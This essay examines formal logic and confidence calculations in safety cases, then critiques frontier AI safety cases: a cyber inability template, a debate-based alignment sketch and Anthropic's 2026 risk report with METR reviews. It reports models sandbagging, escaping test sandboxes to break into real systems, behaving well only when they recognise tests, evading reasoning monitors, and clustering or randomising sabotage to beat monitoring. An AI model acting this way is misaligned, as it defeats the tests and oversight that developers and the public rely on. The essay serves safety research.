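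In the same 2015 paper, Graydon surveyed proposals for formalising assurance arguments. He searched four digital libraries, picked out 72 papers by title and abstract, and kept the 20 that discussed recording an argument in symbolic or deductive logic. Six of the 20 claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none gave substantial evidence. Only Rushby acknowledged that the benefits were a hypothesis that needed testing.

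Graydon also found no good data on what formalisation costs or whom it excludes. He worried that managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors might be unable to read the result. A safety case has to explain to these people how the system stays safe, so formalising it could make the system less safe if the misunderstandings it causes outnumber the errors the checker finds. He proposed experiments to time volunteers as they formalise arguments, and to compare how well people from different professions understand formal and informal versions. AI has since made formal proofs much cheaper to write, which weakens the objection about cost, but many of the people who need to understand a safety case may still be unable to read a formal one.

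Some evidence favours formalisation. Rushby (2013) returned to Holloway's example in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* and noticed that the paragraph on how carefully the software had been developed wasn't properly connected to the rest of the argument. Translating an argument into logic forces the author to say what each piece of evidence is for. But this was one small teaching example, and a careful outline in English might have exposed the same gap.

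### Twenty premises

If the logic is sound, we might try to calculate how confident we should be in the conclusion. Suppose an argument needs twenty premises and we are 99 percent confident in each. If they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82.

Premises in a safety case are often not independent, since one careless team may have produced the evidence for several of them. But the probability that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts, so the probability that all are true is at least

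1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.80,

however they depend on each other. The worst case is that no two premises are ever false together. In the best case, they are all false in the same circumstances, and the probability is 0.99.

These figures are lower bounds on our confidence in the conclusion, which may be true even if a premise is false. But they fall quickly as the number of premises grows. With a hundred premises, the bound is 0.37 if the premises are independent, and zero if we can't assume independence. To guarantee 99 percent confidence in a conclusion from twenty premises, we would need about 99.95 percent confidence in each, and few judgements about a new technology justify that much confidence.

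Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use, although they proposed both. They object that the result is always very low for large arguments and hardly depends on how the argument works. For example, testing and automatic code analysis may address the same worry in different ways, so together they should give more confidence than either alone. The objection is fair, but the bounds are still correct. Anyone who wants a higher figure has to explain why the conclusion would probably be true even if some premises were false.

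Many researchers have proposed more elaborate formulas. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve. Where they could, they reproduced each method's published example and then changed it to see whether the results still made sense. Nine methods gave implausible results. The other three could not be tested this way, two because they lacked a worked example that could be reproduced and one because its example was unsuitable for such changes.

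Bloomfield and Rushby retell a case in which a system's safety argument relied on a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence in that list from 99.9 percent to 0.01 percent, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. With other methods of calculating confidence, a weak claim can go unnoticed among many strong ones.

Proponents offered weak evidence. One team compared its method with the judgements of 31 master's students, but used the same data to set the method's parameters. Another asked 21 safety experts for their opinions after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments, but the experts had no data on whether it did.

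Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should calculate confidence only after accepting every premise as true. They would reject the argument with the doubtful hazard list before calculating anything, and their formula would give it a confidence of about 0.009 percent anyway. This answers the example, but it doesn't show that the numbers experts put into the formula are reliable.

### Do incompleteness theorems apply?

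A safety case is a finite text, so if its author writes it in a formal language, a program can check it like any other proof. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what a theory can never prove, not whether a given proof is valid.

Finding a proof is harder. Rushby's PVS example uses first-order logic, and no program can decide in general whether a sentence of that logic follows from given axioms. But safety arguments mostly need simple parts of the logic, for which programs can find proofs. A truth table with 16 rows is enough for the four-premise argument.

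Incompleteness could matter if a premise is a difficult mathematical claim, such as that a program will run forever. The claim may be true but unprovable in the chosen theory. The developer can still assume it and defend it with other evidence. This leaves more doubt than a proof would, but the argument can still be checked. Chaitin's theorem would matter only if the case had to establish that something has high Kolmogorov complexity.

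A more important difference between safety cases and proofs is that new evidence can overturn a safety case. In classical logic, a conclusion such as "not T" still follows from its premises after we add others. Suppose we discover that our model deliberately failed the test. If we add "not E" to the four premises, they contradict each other, and a contradiction implies everything. The program would still accept the proof that the model can't do the task, along with a proof that it can. To fix the argument, somebody has to remove premise 3, but the logic doesn't show which premise to remove.

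In slides for a 2013 workshop, Rushby wrote that everything looks like a proof to him, but that he had "come to realize an assurance case is not a proof". The case can contain a valid proof at any moment, but people have to keep revising the theory the proof belongs to.

### Strict reasoning with premises that can fail

Some researchers therefore want to keep the standards of proof without putting everything into symbols. One such position, natural language deductivism, keeps the argument in English but requires its premises to guarantee its conclusion. A reviewer checks each step to see whether all the premises could be true and the conclusion false. If so, the author has to add the missing premise or weaken the conclusion.

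Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, applies this standard only to the steps from one claim to another. For the steps from evidence to a claim, reviewers weigh the evidence and accept the claim as a premise if the evidence is strong enough. All the uncertainty is then in the assessment of the evidence.

He gives two reasons for making the other steps strict. The first is that reviewers can check strict steps one at a time, which they need to do in a case of thousands of pages. If a step has a gap, they have to know whether another part of the case covers it. The second is that nobody can estimate the size of the gap. Some missing premise would close it. If we know the premise, we should include it, and if we don't, he argues, we can't say how much doubt it represents. The first reason is strong enough by itself, but the second goes too far, because we could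 look at how often similar arguments have failed in the past without knowing what is missing from this one.

To weigh evidence, Rushby suggests asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In one of his examples, a correct system passes its tests 98.5 percent of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33.1 percent of the time, partly because the testers' standard for a right answer may be wrong. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that the system is correct by only

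98.5 / 33.1 ≈ 3.

If engineers first confirm that the specification is testable, the figures become 99.5 and 13.3 percent, and passing multiplies the odds by about 7.5. Rushby says he made up the underlying probabilities, but the exercise is still useful for finding which evidence is worth improving.

Defeaters deal with evidence that might overturn the case. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step. In *Mechanized Support*, Rushby gives each premise a switch. In our example, let D mean that the model deliberately failed the test, and replace premise 3 with

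not D → E.

While D is off, the proof works as before. If a reviewer turns D on, the program can no longer derive E, and the proof fails. The program can also show that the conclusion might be false if T and S are true but E and Q are false. The premises no longer contradict each other, and this doesn't require a new kind of logic.

Rushby illustrates the process with two hazards that might occur together. The developers argue that the separate safeguards also cover the combination, and the reviewers turn on a defeater for that step. The developers then point to a similar system that has handled the same problem, but the reviewers doubt that it is similar enough and turn on a second defeater. Finally, both sides agree that at least one of the two arguments must be sound, and the proof succeeds again once they add this as a premise. PVS can check that the new premise restores the proof, but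 not whether they were right to agree on it.

Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby have developed over several years, combines these ideas. Authors build the argument from six types of step and separately state any conditions a step relies on, such as the completeness of a list. Reviewers check that the argument is logically sound and search for defeaters. Authors must answer every defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. No one may calculate a probability until this is done, and its main use is to compare arguments or decide where more evidence would help.

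Assurance 2.0's standard for accepting a safety case is that it should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. No program can check this, and reviewers can judge it only if they understand the system well enough to know what they might have missed. They therefore need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong, which is realistic for a car's brakes but not yet for a large language model.

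## Safety cases for frontier AI models

Nobody fully understands how large language models work, so safety cases for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, rely mainly on how the models behave in tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has helped to write two of the most detailed sketches of such cases. One argues that a model cannot cause a certain kind of harm. The other argues that a model capable of causing harm has been trained to be honest enough not to do so.

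### Arguing that a model can't hack

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests the easiest. One such combination is a technical non-expert using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

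Nobody can test on a real power station whether the model would help a non-expert attack it, so the developer uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The model passes if it doesn't raise the non-expert's performance to that of a more skilled attacker, such as a cybersecurity apprentice.

Only the division into conventional and novel attacks is deductive:

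| Step | Kind | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The cyber risk is acceptable because neither conventional nor novel attacks pose an unacceptable risk | Deductive | Every attack is either conventional or novel |
| Novel attacks pose no risk because the developer watches for them and can withdraw the model | Inductive | The developer notices and reacts before serious harm occurs |
| The model doesn't help with conventional attacks because it doesn't help with the easiest ones | Inductive | The list of attacks is good enough, and harder attacks require more ability |
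| The model doesn't help with a particular attack because it does badly in the exercises | Inductive | The exercises predict success against real targets |
| The model does badly in the exercises because its recorded scores are low | Inductive | The testers got the model's best performance |

The step about novel attacks is the weakest. Monitoring detects an attack after it has begun, so it can limit the damage but can't show that the risk is zero. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could outpace the response, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the weights are public, as with Kimi K3, the developer can't withdraw the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also objects that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks without an argument to connect them.

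I also doubt that a model's performance on the easiest attacks is a good guide to its performance on the rest. This kind of inference works for people, but language models sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard.

Low scores on such tests may reflect poor testing or sandbagging, in which the model fails deliberately. The template's main check for sandbagging is to train the model further on examples of successful attacks and see whether its scores jump. This check can fail if the examples don't suit the model. A hostile state might also have a better, secret collection of examples, so Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds cautiously. They assume, without offering support, that misleadingly low scores have no other important causes.

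Researchers working on safety cases in 2024 chose an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because it was the simplest kind. They considered it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. Developers can no longer credibly argue that the strongest models are unable to hack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic started looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Developers of such models have to argue instead that their safeguards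 work or that the models won't misuse their abilities.

### A theorem about debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) address the harder problem of a model that could do serious harm. They imagine an agent, slightly better than people at AI research, that works inside an AI company. It runs for about 12 hours in an offline data centre, does research that would take a person one to two weeks, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues focus most on the danger that the agent falsifies its research.

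People may not be able to judge such research directly, so the developers train the agent through debate. One AI defends an answer and another looks for flaws. They narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for a human judge, or a model that imitates one, to settle.

The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the AIs to play this game about as well as possible.
2. An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
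3. Further training during use keeps that fraction small.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

The mathematics mostly concerns the second claim. In older versions of debate, a dishonest debater could win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose the debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false. But they would have to factor the number to find out which, and that may be practically impossible.

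*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to remove this advantage. A "prover" splits its claim into subclaims, and an "estimator" gives each a probability of being true. The prover gains only by identifying a subclaim whose probability is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can assign every range the same small chance of containing a factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so its expected gain is very small.

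They prove that if certain conditions almost always hold, then in every approximate equilibrium of the game the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small number that depends on how nearly the conditions hold. (In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy.) One condition is that the prover can answer all the subclaims that come up. Another, called stability, is that if each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most

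ρδ

for some fixed number ρ, which should be small.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. If a random quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, only half of all studies still support the drug, which is no longer a majority. Each favourable study had a one in four chance of being wrong, but the conclusion was certain to change, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

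An argument that needs every one of its q subclaims is much less stable. Its ρ is q, because doubts about the subclaims can add up, as they do in a safety case with twenty premises. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that their method takes less work than checking the whole argument when ρ is much smaller than q. The method therefore suits conclusions supported by plenty of overlapping evidence better than it suits ordinary proofs, which a single false step can ruin.

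The theorem has other limits. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims at a time but about a billion for ten. "Correct" means correct according to human judgement on the smallest questions, so the theorem does not protect against a bias that the judges share. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, an error that three of the authors found and fixed.

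### What the theorem leaves unproved

The theorem describes what happens at an equilibrium, but nobody has proved that training a large network reaches one. Buhl and colleagues would look for signs that further training no longer helps. But a model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never rewards them, and training would then appear to have finished. The safety case needs a guarantee against this, which Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get.

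They also leave two evidence boxes in their diagram empty. One is for the claim that such avoidance is the main way training could miss the right equilibrium. The other is for the claim that small errors wouldn't change the result of an exhaustive debate, which is the stability the theorem assumes.

The last two claims of the safety case depend on how the company uses the agent. A low average error rate doesn't rule out sabotage, because the errors can cluster. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run, 0.1 percent of them are wrong, and successful sabotage requires 50 wrong actions. The average run has only 10, but over 1,000 runs the agent could make all 10,000 of its errors in a single run. Any further training in response would come only after the damage was done. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, and they reset the data centre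 to make this harder. But an agent that chooses at random when to sabotage doesn't need to coordinate.

The claim that the agent can't escape also needs good evidence, given what OpenAI's models did in July 2026. An offline data centre should be harder to escape from than a software sandbox, but the agent still sends out files.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Their sketch is most useful as a list of what researchers would have to establish.

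### How confident can anyone be?

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the hacking template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They expanded one small part of the template into a claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

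This fragment has seven components that need a probability. To be 95 percent confident in its conclusion, we would have to be about 99.3 percent confident in each component. That much confidence seems hard to justify for the claim that monitoring will detect every new type of attack within a day. The full safety case has many more components, and 95 percent may not be enough when the possible harm is severe.

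Barrett and colleagues noticed a circularity. The developer monitors for novel attacks because nobody can predict them. If any doubt remains about the monitoring, the developer must assess the risk, which means estimating the harm from those same unpredictable attacks.

To estimate probabilities for the template's eight defeaters, Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts. The panel gave seven of the defeaters a 62 to 73 percent chance of being valid objections. The eighth, that a scheming model could hide its abilities even from further training, got only 19 percent. The estimates changed little when they repeated the process ten times, but this shows only that the method is consistent, since similar models can repeat the same mistake and nobody knows the right answers. Human experts were also sceptical of quantitative methods in a study that Barrett and colleagues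 cite, where 13 of 19 safety practitioners viewed them negatively and only one positively.

Their other proposals look more useful. They want people from outside the company to try to break the safety case, because the people who write it are trying to show that the system is safe. An outside review of a missile defence system, for example, found a risk of accidental launch. They suggest that developers prioritise defeaters by how likely each is to be valid, how much it would weaken the case and how much work it would take to resolve. They also call for standard guidelines on assessing confidence in a safety case, and recommend showing that confidence visually to executives who may have little technical background.

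### Testing the finished model is not enough

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, make the more basic criticism that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin to design a system and keep it up to date until the system is retired. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. For AI safety cases, researchers mostly examine a finished model and argue that it is safe to release.

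This criticism is fair because developers choose the training data and methods, which affect which dangers arise. But the comparison with aircraft is imperfect, because engineers can calculate how a thicker wing spar will behave, while AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, so the reasoning in a safety case has to shift from deduction towards induction and statistics. Sometimes nobody knows the right answers, and the developer can argue only that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. That argument shows little about how safe the new system is if nobody ever assessed the old one.

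Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for safety cases and want software to update each case as new test results and data from real use come in. Many companies build products on a model that its developer can change without telling them, so a safety case based on last month's tests may describe a model that is no longer in use.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

In its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. The report covers the company's models up to 15 July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5. One of its main conclusions is that the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is "low". Anthropic previously rated this risk "very low" and thinks the evidence could still support that rating. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series, called the risk very low "but not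 fully negligible".

The argument about misalignment has eight claims, most of them qualified by words such as "unlikely". Anthropic claims that its models probably don't have strong abilities they can use covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, but it calls this only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were unknown and affected the model's behaviour everywhere.

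Anthropic has four lines of evidence against severe hidden misalignment: experience with its earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and an alignment assessment of those models. Unlike the seven components in Barrett's fragment, these all support the same conclusion, so they don't all have to be right. If each had a one in five chance of misleading us, and they failed independently, the chance that all four would mislead us is

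0.2^4 = 0.0016,

or about one in 600. But they probably aren't independent. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could undermine the alignment assessment and much of the experience with earlier models at the same time.

Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also warns that the models may have stronger covert abilities than it thinks, that dangerous traits might appear suddenly as models grow, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular circumstances and be hard to find. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with Anthropic's practices, including training that put pressure on the reasoning models write before they answer. This makes that reasoning less reliable as evidence, because a model can learn to write what graders reward.

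METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

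METR had much more access for its November review of the section on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public can't easily check this judgement, as it could check a Lean proof by rerunning the checker, and has to trust METR. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

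### When a model recognises a test

All of these arguments rely to some extent on the premise that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. This premise matters more than any other for a model too large to inspect completely. The evidence for it is getting weaker. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

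Suppose a model sabotages one task in a thousand whenever it thinks nobody is testing it. If it never recognises a test, it has only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without being caught, so a clean record is good evidence against this much sabotage. Now suppose it recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves well in those. It then sabotages only one test in 100,000, and the chance of a clean record is

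0.99999^3,000 ≈ 0.97.

A model that never sabotages anything and a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would both have a clean record, so the 3,000 tests provide almost no evidence about which kind we have. Running more of the same tests helps only if the model sometimes fails to recognise them.

A model that recognises a test may behave well because it always does, or only because it knows it is being tested. We can't tell which from its good behaviour in that test.

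Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that its case doesn't depend on tests alone. Its report also describes automated monitoring of the models' use inside the company, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes that limit what the models can do. Monitoring real use is a good answer because it observes the behaviour that matters. But it works only if the monitor detects sabotage, and the same OpenAI system card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Limits on access don't depend on the model's honesty, so they are a stronger answer where the model can do its job within them.

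A proof about the model's weights would avoid this problem, since it would cover every input whether or not the model took it for a test. No law that I know of requires one. Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to justify why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable. California's 2025 SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Both call for reasoned argument. A law requiring proof would first need a formal specification of the danger, and most of the dangers in these reports have none.
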